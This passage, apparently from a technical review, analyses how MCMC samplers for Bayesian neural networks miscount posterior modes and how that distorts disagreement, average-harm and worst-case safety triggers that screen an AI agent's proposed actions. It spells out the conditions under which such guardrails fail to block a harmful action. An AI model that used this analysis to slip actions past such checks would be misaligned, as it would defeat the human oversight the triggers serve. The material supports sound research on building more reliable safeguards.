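Small modes are even harder to weight correctly. If B holds only 1% of the probability and the chain still leaves it with probability 0.001 per step, the chain must enter B from A with a probability of only about 0.00001 per step for the flows to balance. In 90% of 10,000-step runs that start in A, the chain never enters B, so the estimated weight of B is zero. In the other 10%, the chain stays in B for hundreds of steps. The estimates from these runs average about 9%, and most of them are also wrong.

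These chains are fast compared with the worst cases of tempering under Woodard and colleagues' bound, where a run of a million steps would almost certainly never cross between modes.

### Runs without a crossing

If the chain never leaves its starting mode, it gives that mode a weight of 1 and every other mode a weight of 0, whatever the true weights are. Geyer cites a theorem that, under mild conditions, the starting point does not affect the long-run variance, but such a run is too short for the theorem to apply.

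The calculated error bar can't be relied on to reveal the problem either, since it comes from the same samples. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with two elongated Gaussian modes that form an L in the plane. In the run they show, the chain first moved from one mode to the other after about 1,000 steps. Just before the crossing, the effective sample size (the number of steps divided by the estimated autocorrelation time) was far above 100 for the horizontal coordinate, which would normally count as adequate. It dropped sharply afterward because the samples now included the slow movement between modes.

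Running more chains doesn't necessarily help. In the example with two equal modes, suppose a user runs 1,000 chains of 100 steps, all starting in A. The average estimate of A's weight is 0.954, with a standard error of only 0.005, although the true weight is 0.5. A single chain of 100,000 steps, the same total, would have a typical error of 0.05, about a ninth of the short chains' error, and its error bar would be accurate.

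Starting the chains from separately trained networks doesn't correct the mode weights either. If no chain crosses between modes, adding more chains only measures more precisely how often training ends in each mode.

### Cyclical MCMC

The most direct evidence of an error that longer runs don't remove concerns cyclical MCMC, a cheap form of tempering for deep learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, introduced it to collect networks from several modes in one training run. The step size starts large in each cycle, which helps the chain to leave its current mode, and then shrinks so that the chain can explore the mode it has reached. At step k of a cycle with L steps, the step size is

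(α₀/2) × [cos(π(k − 1)/L) + 1]

which falls from α₀ to nearly zero. In the early part of the cycle, the algorithm adds no noise and simply trains the network. It then turns the noise on and collects samples. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues used four cycles of 50 passes through the training data, with the first 80% of each cycle for exploration. They took three samples per cycle, or twelve networks in all.

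No step of this procedure checks whether the new mode should get a quarter of the samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose weighting each cycle by the harmonic mean of its samples' likelihoods. But the harmonic mean of three likelihoods always lies between the lowest and the highest, so it reflects how well the networks fit and carries almost no information about the mode's volume. In the earlier example, mode A is twice as high as mode B but a tenth as wide. Weighting by height alone would give A about 67%, when its true weight is 17%.

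Even with unlimited samples, the harmonic mean would estimate a cycle's posterior probability divided by the prior probability of the region it covers, so it would give the right mode weights only if all the regions had the same prior probability. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that the sampled networks had similar likelihoods and suggested weighting every cycle equally, which would give A 50%.

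The test on a known distribution could not show whether the cyclical sampler recovers unequal mode weights. It used 25 Gaussian modes in a plane, all with the same height and width, so equal shares were correct. With four chains of 50,000 steps each, an ordinary Langevin sampler found four of the modes and the cyclical one found all 25, which shows that the cycles help the chain find modes.

### The test with unequal widths

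Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On cyclical MCMC sampling*, tested exactly that. Their target was a one-dimensional mixture with half of its probability in a Gaussian centred at 5 with standard deviation 1, and half in a Gaussian centred at −5 with standard deviation c. They ran 1,000 cycles of 5,000 steps and kept the state at the end of each cycle. Within a cycle, the inverse temperature followed

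β(t) = [1 + cos(2πt)]/2

where t runs from 0 to 1, except that they never let it fall below 0.001. The chain thus starts at β = 1, becomes very hot in the middle of the cycle and cools back to β = 1. Each step was a Metropolis step that was correct for the temperature at that moment.

With equal widths (c = 1), the estimated weight of the mode at 5 was 0.497. With c = 0.1, it was 0.87, although the true value was still 0.5. Chance can't explain the difference, because if the cycles were independent, an estimate from 1,000 samples would have a standard deviation of only 0.016.

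The formula for mode weights in flattened distributions roughly accounts for the figure. Suppose two one-dimensional modes have equal weights at β = 1 and one is ten times as wide as the other. At inverse temperature β, the wide mode's weight is 10^(1−β) times the narrow mode's, so its share is 89% at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.17. A chain that stops crossing between modes at about this point as it cools will keep that share until the end of the cycle, when the correct share is 50%.

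The effect would be much larger in more dimensions. With 20 dimensions and a twofold difference in width, a chain that stopped crossing at β = 0.17 would land in the narrow mode about once in 100,000 cycles, so a run of 1,000 cycles would almost certainly miss it.

Unequal mode widths also slow parallel and simulated tempering, but those methods use an acceptance rule to determine whether a state moves to another temperature. In the one-dimensional example, the narrow mode's peak is ten times as high as the wide one's, so its states have lower energy and move to colder temperatures more readily. This compensates for how rarely hot chains find the narrow mode, and the mode weights converge to the correct values in a long enough run. Cyclical MCMC cools on a fixed schedule wherever the chain is, so running more cycles of the same length makes its estimate of 0.87 more precise without correcting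 the error.

### When cyclical MCMC works and what it preserves

Wang and colleagues prove two results that explain both outcomes. The first concerns chains that mix fast at every temperature. Their proof follows a measure V of the distance between the chain's distribution and the flattened posterior that it is meant to sample at that moment. (V is the variance of the ratio of the two densities, and it is zero when they are identical.) From one step to the next, it satisfies

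V_j ≤ (1 − λ_j + α_j) × V_(j−1) + α_j

Here λ_j is a version of the spectral gap, and α_j measures how much the target changes when the temperature changes. Mixing brings the chain closer to its target, but each temperature change moves the target away. If λ and α are constant, the bound on V converges to α/(λ − α). A longer cycle changes the temperature more gradually, so α shrinks in proportion to 1/L and the remaining error can be made arbitrarily small.

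The required cycle length L grows as mixing slows. For the cosine schedule, α is at most πC/L, where C is a constant at least as large as the range of the energy. That range is at least about 115,000 for the ten-class classifier with 50,000 training examples discussed earlier, so L must be much larger than 360,000/λ for the proof to guarantee a small error. This is a long cycle even with λ = 1, and if λ is exponentially small in the number of weights, L must be exponentially large. The bound covers the worst case, so a shorter cycle may be enough in practice. The result also assumes, in effect, that the weights lie in a bounded region.

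The second result covers the more common case in which crossings stop partway through the cooling. Choose a step in the second half of the cycle after which a chain inside a mode has a probability of at most δ₁ of leaving it before the cycle ends. Let δ₂ be the largest remaining error in how well the chain explores that mode by the end, and let r be the probability that the chain is outside the core of every mode at the chosen step. Wang and colleagues prove that the final distribution is within δ₁ + δ₂ + r of

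q₁Π₁ + q₂Π₂ + … + q_JΠ_J

where Π_j is the true posterior restricted to mode j, and q_j is the probability that the chain was in the core of mode j at the chosen step. The shape of each mode is therefore nearly right, but the mode weights q_j come from the middle of the cycle and need not be close to the true ones.

A second simulation shows both parts of this result. It used 25 Gaussian modes in a plane, each with a weight of 4%, and ran for a billion steps (50,000 cycles of 20,000 steps). When all the modes had the same variance, the sampler recovered the weights. When the variance of mode i was 1/i of the first one's, making the widest mode five times as wide as the narrowest, the estimated weights were poor. In both cases the sampler reproduced the shape of the 25th mode well. Other temperature schedules gave similar results.

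Wang and colleagues analyse a different algorithm from the one Zhang and colleagues used on neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm explores by training without noise instead of sampling at high temperature, and it estimates gradients from small batches of data. Its mode weights therefore depend on where training ends, and Wang and colleagues' theorems can't be used to predict the direction of the error. But the algorithm has no step to correct an error in either direction.

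Zhang and colleagues prove convergence, but their proof leaves out the exploration stage, and Wang and colleagues call its bounds uninformative. The bound on the distance to the posterior has two parts. The first becomes small only if the sum of the step sizes grows without limit, but then the second grows. The main image experiments also sampled a cold posterior with a temperature of about 0.0045, so even a perfect sampler would not have produced the mode weights of the ordinary posterior.

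Wang and colleagues suggest that cyclical MCMC's bias towards flatter modes makes it overestimate epistemic uncertainty, and they think this overestimate may be useful for prediction. The bias doesn't necessarily cause an overestimate on every input, because a mode can be wide in weight space and still contain networks that all make the same prediction.

### Noisy energies make swaps too easy

Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, has the acceptance step that cyclical MCMC lacks, but it needs exact energies, and computing them for a large training set takes a lot of computation. *Non-convex Learning via Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) estimates the energy from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, and scales the result up to the full set. Swaps based on these estimates are biased even if the estimates themselves are right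 on average.

Let δ be the difference in inverse temperature between the colder and the hotter chain, and suppose each energy estimate has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The uncapped swap ratio becomes

exp[δ × (U(θ_c) − U(θ_h)) + √2 × δσW]

where W is a standard normal variable. The exponential increases the ratio more when W is positive than it decreases it when W is equally negative. Since the average of exp(sW) is exp(s²/2), the noise multiplies the ratio by exp(δ²σ²) on average. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, the chains ran at temperatures 1 and 10, so δ = 0.9, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2. The uncapped ratio was therefore too large by a factor of exp(3.24), or about 26.

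Their correction subtracts the same amount in the exponent. If Û is the estimated energy, the swap probability is

min{1, exp[δ × (Û(θ_c) − Û(θ_h)) − δ²σ²]}

Before the cap at 1, the average of this expression equals the exact ratio. The cap lowers the average swap probability below the exact one, as Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*.

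This makes swaps rarer but doesn't bias the target. To preserve the target, the probabilities of a swap and its reverse need to have the right ratio, a condition called detailed balance. Ceperley and Dewing proved in *The Penalty Method for Random Walks with Uncertain Energies* (1999) that a capped rule of this form satisfies detailed balance exactly on average.

The table shows what this means for the noise level and temperatures in Deng and colleagues' test when the hotter chain's state has an energy 3.33 units higher than the colder chain's. With that difference, an exact rule would accept the swap with probability exp(−3).

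| Swap rule | Probability of the swap | Probability of the reverse swap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact energies | 5.0% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Noisy energies, no correction | 23% | 93% | 0.25 |
| Noisy energies, with correction | 3.0% | 61% | 0.05 |

Without the correction, high-energy states enter the colder chain about five times too easily relative to the reverse move. The colder chain then samples a distribution closer to the flattened posterior, and its mode weights shift toward the flattened ones. If the noise is extremely strong, the chains accept about half of all swaps regardless of their energies.

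The simulations are consistent with this. In the test above, the target had 40% of its probability in a mode at −3 and 60% in a mode at 2. Over 100,000 steps, a Langevin chain without swaps tended to get stuck. Uncorrected swaps made quick progress at first but left a large bias, while corrected swaps came close to the true distribution. Ceperley and Dewing found a similar distortion in a double well with noise of standard deviation 2. Ignoring the noise made the density much too smooth, and their correction recovered the true density to within statistical error.

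### What the correction assumes and costs

The correction is exact if the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, even if the variance differs between states. In that case, Li and colleagues replace σ² with the average of the two variances, and *Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (2025) notes that the detailed-balance argument still holds when the noise level depends on both states. In practice nobody knows the variance, and Ceperley and Dewing warn that it is harder to estimate precisely than the energy difference.

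Deng and colleagues estimate the variance of the energy noise from repeated energy estimates and update it during the run. They also tried noise from a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The average of the uncapped ratio is then infinite, so the derivation no longer applies, but the corrected sampler still came close to the target in their example. That is encouraging, but the example was one-dimensional, so it is weak evidence about noise in a network with millions of weights.

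A larger difficulty is that strong noise makes corrected swaps extremely rare. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across training examples. With 50,000 examples and minibatches of 256, the energy estimate has a standard deviation of 50,000 × 0.5/√256, or about 1,560. For chains at β = 1 and β = 0.9, the correction multiplies the swap ratio by exp(−24,400).

If the inverse temperatures differ by only 0.001, the factor is exp(−2.4), and two states of equal energy swap about 27% of the time. Zhou's theorem requires roughly this spacing for a million weights, so a ladder with thousands of temperatures would also work despite the noise, but it would need thousands of copies of the network.

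Deng and colleagues used two chains. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found that the exact corrections were thousands of times larger than the losses, which prevented any swaps. They therefore divided the correction by a factor F. A larger F allows more swaps but brings back more of the bias.

In a test on two widely separated modes with strong noise, the full correction (F = 1) kept the sampler unbiased but produced no swaps in 100,000 steps, so the sampler stayed in one mode. Setting F = 2 introduced a slight bias, but the sampler accepted 0.4% of swaps and gave the best approximation to the target. The acceptance rate rose to 7.1% with F = 4 and 46% with no correction, but the errors in the final distribution were larger than with F = 2.

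On the image data, accuracy was best with an initial F of about 300,000, which removes nearly all of the correction. Deng and colleagues also lowered both temperatures during training because they aimed to classify well. The first five swaps brought the largest gain in performance. A few swaps can help a chain find a better mode, but even without bias, they are far too few to measure how much probability each mode holds.

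Reducing the noise would allow more swaps without adding bias. In *Accelerating Convergence of Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC via Variance Reduction*, Deng, Karagiannis and colleagues (2020) compute the exact energy every m steps and use minibatches only to estimate how much it has changed since then. If the minibatch energies of the old and new states have a correlation of 0.99, the best version of this method leaves 2% of the variance. Even then, the factor in the example with β = 1 and β = 0.9 would be about exp(−490).

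### Noisy gradients raise the temperature

Minibatches also affect the chain between swaps. The Langevin algorithm deliberately adds noise with variance 2ηT at temperature T, where η is the step size. If the gradient estimate has variance v in some direction, each step adds a further η²v. Li and colleagues observe that this amounts to a higher temperature:

T_effective = T + ηv/2

For example, if ηv = 1, a chain meant to run at T = 1 runs at T = 1.5 (β = 0.67). In the 20-dimensional example with a twofold difference in width, this cuts the narrow mode's share from 50% to 1%, even if the chain runs long enough to mix. In a real network, v differs between directions and between modes, so no single temperature describes the whole effect.

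Li and colleagues compensate for the gradient noise by adding less noise themselves. An exact correction needs the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which has 10¹² entries for a network with a million weights, so a large network would need a much cruder approximation. The alternative is to shrink the step size towards zero, as the standard convergence theory requires. That removes the extra heat from the gradient noise, but the chain then takes longer to cross between modes, which increases the error of a finite run.

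## Do wrong mode weights change the uncertainty reported on a novel input?

A wrong mode weight changes the reported uncertainty only on inputs where the modes make different predictions. On such an input, it can put the score on the wrong side of a trigger's threshold. The modes usually agree on familiar inputs, so the same error barely changes ordinary validation results.

### From the mode weight to the score

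Take the photograph of a cow on a beach. Suppose networks in mode 1 rely on the background and give "cow" a probability of p₁ = 0.05, while networks in mode 2 rely on shape and give it p₂ = 0.95. If mode 1 has a mode weight of w, the predictive average is

w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂

A sampler that gives mode 1 the weight ŵ computes the same expression with ŵ in place of w. Subtracting one from the other gives

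error in the average = (ŵ − w) × (p₁ − p₂)

The variance follows in a similar way. A network from mode 1 differs from the average by (1 − w)(p₁ − p₂), and one from mode 2 differs by w(p₁ − p₂) in the opposite direction. Squaring these distances and weighting them by w and 1 − w gives the variance between modes:

w(1 − w)²(p₁ − p₂)² + (1 − w)w²(p₁ − p₂)² = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)²

Predictions also vary somewhat between networks within a mode. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances within the two modes, this variation adds w v₁ + (1 − w)v₂ to the total variance. The examples below set v₁ and v₂ to zero to isolate the effect of the mode weight.

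In the table, each mode has a true posterior probability of 0.5. The weight of 0.87 comes from Wang and colleagues' test of cyclical MCMC, where the true value was also 0.5. Mutual information is in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), and the trigger fires above 0.3 nats.

| Weight given to mode 1 | Average probability of "cow" | Variance | Mutual information | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.2025 | 0.49 | fires |
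| 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.184 | 0.46 | fires |
| 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.092 | 0.25 | does not fire |
| 1.00 (mode 2 missing) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | does not fire |

With a weight of 0.87, the system would assign 83% probability to the label "camel", and the trigger would let the label through. The averaged prediction is also off by 0.33, which matters for triggers that act on predicted harm instead of disagreement.

Moderate errors in the mode weight don't stop the trigger from firing here, because it fires for any reported weight between about 0.17 and 0.83. When the true weight is ½, an error in either direction lowers the reported variance, but a small error lowers it only slightly, because the factor ŵ(1 − ŵ) equals ¼ − (ŵ − ½)². The chain that switched between two equal modes with probability 0.001 per step had a typical error of 0.15 after 10,000 steps, which made the reported variance 9% too low on average.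 After 1,000 steps, the typical error was 0.38, which made the variance nearly 60% too low on average.

For other true weights, a single run can overstate the variance. But if ŵ is unbiased, the mean of ŵ(1 − ŵ) is w(1 − w) minus the variance of ŵ. Random errors in the mode weight therefore make the networks' disagreement look smaller, on average, than it is.

In the extreme case, the sampler misses a mode. The reported uncertainty then includes only the disagreement within the visited mode, however much the missing networks' predictions would have differed. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the same failure in single-mode approximations, which systematically underestimate the uncertainty that comes from qualitatively different solutions.

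### Overcounted modes and false alarms

Wrong mode weights can also make the trigger fire when it should not. Suppose the data have nearly ruled out the networks that recognise cows by shape, so that mode 2 holds only 1% of the posterior probability. The correct variance for the cow on the beach is then 0.008 and the mutual information is 0.03 nats, far below the threshold. If half of the samples come from mode 2, the variance is 0.2025 and the mutual information is 0.49 nats, as in the first row of the table, and the trigger fires. For this false alarm to occur, mode 2 must receive about 17 times its true weight.

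Errors of that size occur easily when chains don't cross between modes. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) gives an example with 30 data points drawn from two bell curves, one centred at 5 with two thirds of the probability and the other centred at −5. The model fixes these proportions and estimates the two centres. Its posterior has a correct mode and one with the centres swapped. Four of the eight chains ended in the swapped mode.

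If 20 of the points lie near 5, swapping the centres halves the density at each of those points and doubles it at the other 10, so the likelihood falls by a factor of 2¹⁰. Since the two modes have the same volume, the swapped one holds about 0.1% of the posterior probability, but counting all chains equally would give it 50%. Yao and colleagues point out that even after finding every mode, it is difficult to compute their relative weights, because this requires integrating the posterior density over each mode.

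### Why ordinary validation misses the error

For a photograph of a cow on grass, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.94. The average is 0.945 with equal mode weights and 0.949 with a weight of 0.87 for mode 1. The mutual information is about 0.0002 nats with equal weights and 0.0001 with unequal weights, so the trigger correctly stays off in both cases.

The difference would be hard to detect with validation data. Suppose every validation image were like this one and the correctly weighted average were perfectly calibrated. The wrong mode weights would then raise the average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label) by only 0.00014. The difference in loss varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.017, so distinguishing the increase from chance would take about 60,000 images. The comparison would also require predictions made with the correct mode weights,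 which the user doesn't have.

A general bound on the sampler's error doesn't show which inputs are affected either. Egéa and colleagues bound the error of any posterior average using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two probability densities. If a sampler gets the shapes of both modes right but gives one a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.5, this distance is 0.41. The bound is then 0.44 for the cow on the beach, where the actual error is 0.33, and 0.78 for the cow on grass, where the actual error is 0.004.

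All this assumes that modes can give similar predictions on familiar inputs and different ones elsewhere. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, show that this can happen in small networks with one hidden layer. They restrict the hidden-layer weights to a finite list of candidates, so they can compute the predictive distribution exactly, as a mixture weighted by each candidate's posterior probability. They construct 1,000 candidates that should all fit the training data equally well, without simply renumbering or rescaling neurons. At new inputs, these candidates fall into groups with clearly different predictions.

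The result is less uniform when the candidates are random. With 200,000 random candidates and ten input dimensions, up to 98% of them contributed noticeably to the prediction in some settings. With more input dimensions, a single candidate often dominated when the number of training examples was close to the number of hidden neurons, and there would then be no second mode to weight wrongly. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous range of weights might fill the gaps between the groups of predictions, but they argue that an approximation based on one good candidate would still be overconfident.

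*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from larger networks. The paper studied copies of the language model BERT trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The resulting networks fell into two clusters, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them.

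On unusual test sentences, networks in one cluster tended to ignore word order. Such a network may predict that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat", because the words overlap. Networks in the other cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure. A sampler confined to one cluster would have reported little disagreement on the unusual sentences.

Juneja and colleagues compared trained networks rather than posterior samples, so their clusters don't show how much posterior probability each kind of network holds. Accuracy on ordinary sentences also differed somewhat between the clusters, so validation can detect part of the difference between modes. But validation measures how well each mode predicts, not how much posterior weight it has.

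### Copies that make no difference

The strongest objection to worrying about mode weights is that most modes are copies of others, and Wiese and colleagues proved that a sampler needs only one mode from each set of copies. The samples can even be scattered among the copies, as long as they cover all the functions that matter.

The same holds for disagreement. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that a posterior spread evenly over all the renumberings of one network has no variance in its predictions. This is the p₁ = p₂ case of the two-mode formula, in which no value of ŵ can cause an error.

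Rügamer also shows that a chain can fail to mix across copies without harm. Under assumptions that hold for many samplers with small steps, a chain almost surely never leaves the copy it starts in. In experiments on networks with 5 to 40 hidden neurons, the expected number of switches between copies was below one per chain, although even five neurons allow 120 renumberings. The predictions still converged to the true function as the training data grew.

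Networks with more neurons than they need have a further kind of redundancy. Two neurons can do the work of one, splitting it in any proportion without changing the function or its prior probability. The equivalent settings then form a continuous surface instead of separate points. In Rügamer's experiments, the chains explored these surfaces, and the observed splits closely matched the theory.

These results answer the question for copies, but not for modes that compute different functions. Rügamer generated the data from a network that the model could represent, so with enough data the posterior concentrated on one function. In the example of the cow on the beach, two functions fit the training data, and a chain that samples only one of them understates the uncertainty.

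### Paths between modes

Some modes that look separate may belong to one connected region. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran ten chains on a seven-layer network and compared the sampled weights layer by layer. The chains stayed in separate clusters in the first layer. In deeper layers the clusters spread out and overlapped, then tightened again in the output layer. Sommer and colleagues conclude that the number of chains needed may not grow with network size, since only the few distinct modes of the early layers require separate chains.

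Results from larger networks also support this. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* measures how predictions improve as more chains are averaged. For a fully connected network on a regression task and a convolutional network on images of clothing, the score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. If the posterior had many important regions separated by high barriers, we would expect the score to keep rising for longer.

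That is good evidence that a few chains suffice for accurate predictions on ordinary data. It is weaker evidence about novel inputs, because a score on familiar data also levels off if the remaining modes agree there but disagree elsewhere. Sommer and colleagues leave out-of-distribution detection as an open question. They also found that separate chains in a well-calibrated model made substantially different predictions, so the chains were not interchangeable despite the overlap in deeper layers.

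"Connected" can also mean different things. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) distinguishes curved paths of low loss, which can link independently trained networks, from straight ones. A straight path typically has low loss only if the networks shared the early part of their training, or if the neurons of one are renumbered to match the other. Otherwise, the midpoint of the straight line often has a much higher loss than either end.

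Even a path along which the loss never rises can be hard for a sampler to follow. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) built curved paths between image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but its curvature rose sharply towards the middle. When they restarted noisy training partway along a path and kept the network on the path, it drifted back to the nearer end. It drifted faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, both of which add noise.

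A chain will rarely enter the middle of the path because, as with narrow modes, the region of low loss there has little volume. Higher curvature makes that region narrower than it is at the ends. Physicists call this an entropic barrier, and Yao and colleagues note that raising the temperature doesn't lower it.

Di Carlo and colleagues studied noisy training rather than posterior sampling, and they had to hold the networks on the path artificially. Without that constraint, the networks drifted off it in other directions, so a sampler might find an easier route. But the existence of a low-loss path doesn't show that a chain will traverse it within a realistic run.

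Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, found a similar gap between single networks and posteriors. They approximated an image classifier's posterior with an independent bell curve for each weight, repeated this from different random seeds, and moved in a straight line between the resulting approximations. As they made the networks up to 32 times as wide, the network at the centre of the bell curves lost less accuracy along this line. But the averaged predictions of networks sampled from the bell curves were still much worse in the middle than at the ends.

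Ryum and Kang trace this to the hidden layers' outputs. Averaging two sets of weights shrinks each layer's output, so the same random variation in the weights is about twice as large relative to the output. Most of the problem disappeared when they halved the variation at the midpoint and reduced it less towards the ends. This suggests that the region of good networks is narrower in the middle, although bell curves along a straight line only roughly approximate the posterior that an MCMC chain explores.

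Networks in one connected region can also make different predictions. Fisher and Marzouk observe that their candidates, whose predictions differ, might turn out to lie in one such region once symmetries are taken into account. A chain that moves slowly through a region like this can still sample its parts in the wrong proportions, just as it can with separate modes.

### Errors that matter on a given input

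With more than two modes, the variance between them is the sum over all pairs j and k of

w_j w_k (p_j − p_k)²

Each pair of modes contributes only if their predictions for the input differ. Suppose modes A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the cow on the beach, A and B both give "cow" a probability of 5%, and C gives it 95%. The mutual information is 0.34 nats, and the trigger fires. If the sampler swaps the weights of A and B, the mutual information stays the same. If it gives C a weight of 0.05 and divides the rest between A and B in any proportion, the mutual information falls to 0.12 nats and the trigger doesn't fire.

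Whether a sampling error changes the trigger's decision also depends on C's true weight. If C held only 10% of the posterior probability, the correct score would be 0.21 nats and the trigger would stay off even with perfect sampling, so missing C altogether would not change the decision.

A and B may disagree on a different photograph. Swapping their weights then changes the averaged prediction, and giving nearly all of their combined weight to one of them can hide the disagreement. A user who checks the mode weights on one set of inputs therefore can't assume that the remaining errors are harmless on a novel input.

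## Which safety triggers are most exposed to miscounted modes?

Triggers that average over the sampled networks are the most exposed, because every error in a mode weight shifts their score. A trigger that acts on the most alarming plausible prediction can still work when the sampler badly undercounts a mode, but it raises more false alarms. No design helps if the sampler misses the only mode that predicts harm.

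### Three trigger designs

A disagreement trigger fires when the variance or mutual information of the sampled networks' predictions passes a threshold, as in the cow-on-the-beach example. The other two designs need networks that predict the probability of harm from a proposed action. An average-harm trigger blocks the action if the mean of these predictions is too high. A worst-case trigger blocks it if any plausible hypothesis predicts a high probability of harm.

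Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, analyse average-harm and worst-case triggers as guardrails that accept or reject each action an AI agent proposes. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. Following the most pessimistic member avoids this, because the true probability of harm can't exceed the committee's highest prediction.

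In a Bayesian neural network, each functionally distinct mode can serve as a hypothesis, with its mode weight as the hypothesis's share of the posterior probability. Suppose three hypotheses have shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and they give an action harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9. The average harm is

0.60 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545

The table shows what happens when the sampler's reported share for the third hypothesis changes and the other two hypotheses split the rest in their true proportions. The disagreement trigger fires above 0.1 nats of mutual information, and the other two triggers block above a harm probability of 0.05. The plausibility cutoff is α. With these three hypotheses, the third counts as plausible if its reported share is at least α.

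| Reported share of the third hypothesis | Disagreement | Average harm | Worst case, α = 0.005 | Worst case, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.14 nats, fires | 0.0545, blocks | blocks | blocks |
| 0.01 | 0.035 nats, does not fire | 0.019, passes | blocks | passes |
| 0 (missing) | 0 nats, does not fire | 0.01, passes | passes | passes |

The average-harm trigger fails first. Its score is 0.01 + 0.89 × the reported share, so it stops blocking once the share falls below 0.045, an undercount of only 10%. This is partly because the true average is so close to the threshold. If the third hypothesis held 30% of the probability, the average harm would be 0.277, and the sampler would have to undercount that hypothesis nearly sevenfold before the action passed. The worst-case trigger with α = 0.005 still blocks after a tenfold undercount in the original example and a sixtyfold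 undercount in this variant.

Tempering can produce larger errors than these. Suppose the third hypothesis is a mode half as wide as the others in each of 20 dimensions, and an approximate sampler keeps the mode weights of the flattened posterior at β = 0.5. The sampler would give that hypothesis a share of about 0.02% instead of 5%, and the action would pass every trigger in the table.

A small sample can also miss the mode, even with perfect sampling. Zhang and colleagues' cyclical sampler kept twelve networks for CIFAR-10. Twelve independent draws from the correct posterior would miss a mode with 5% of the probability 54% of the time, and it would take 90 such draws to include it with 99% probability. With twelve networks, each one represents at least 8% of the reported probability, so the worst-case trigger with either value of α uses the highest harm prediction among the twelve.

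Disagreement is also a weak measure of danger because it is low even when the networks agree that an action is harmful. If the sampler assigned a share of 0.99 to the third hypothesis, the mutual information would be only 0.02 nats, and the disagreement trigger would stay off. The average predicted harm would be 0.89, so the other two triggers would block the action. A disagreement trigger is therefore better for decisions such as whether to ask a person to check a diagnosis than for deciding whether an action is safe.

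### The plausible set and its guarantee

Bengio and colleagues define the plausible set by ranking the hypotheses from most to least probable. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be their posterior probabilities in that order. The nth hypothesis belongs to the set if

P_n ≥ α × (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n)

so each member holds at least a fraction α of the probability of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. With shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the sum for the third hypothesis is 1, so it belongs to the set if α is at most 0.05. The second belongs if α is at most 0.35/0.95, or 0.37. The most probable hypothesis always belongs.

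Their main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted in the plausible set

at every time step and for every proposed action, as long as

α < δ × prior probability of the true hypothesis

For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and the user accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.0005. The α of 0.005 in the example would be small enough only if the prior were above 10%.

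The proof tracks the posterior probability of the true hypothesis as data arrive. Misleading data can lower this probability, but its reciprocal doesn't increase on average from one observation to the next. A standard inequality for such processes then implies that the probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior value. If it never falls that low, the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set, so the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true hypothesis's prediction.

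The data need not be independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the result also covers an agent whose actions influence what it observes. But the list of hypotheses must be countable and include the true one with a non-zero prior probability. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so a user would first have to group the sampled networks into separate hypotheses.

A user would have to group copies of the same network into one hypothesis. With α = 0.04, the plausible set can hold at most 25 hypotheses of equal probability. If the user counted the 48 equivalent settings of three tanh neurons as separate hypotheses, copies of the leading network could fill the set and exclude every other function.

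The guarantee also assumes the exact posterior. If a sampler undercounts the true hypothesis by a factor of at most K, dividing α by K restores the guarantee. With K = 1,000, the α of 0.0005 would become 0.0000005. But the user would have to know K, and K is infinite if the sampler misses the mode entirely. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

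A simpler theorem covers data that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Its trigger multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.006, 0.0035 and 0.045, so the trigger uses the third hypothesis's prediction of 0.9 and blocks the action. It would keep blocking until the reported share of that hypothesis fell below about 0.007. The theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the prediction used is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

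### The exploding bandit

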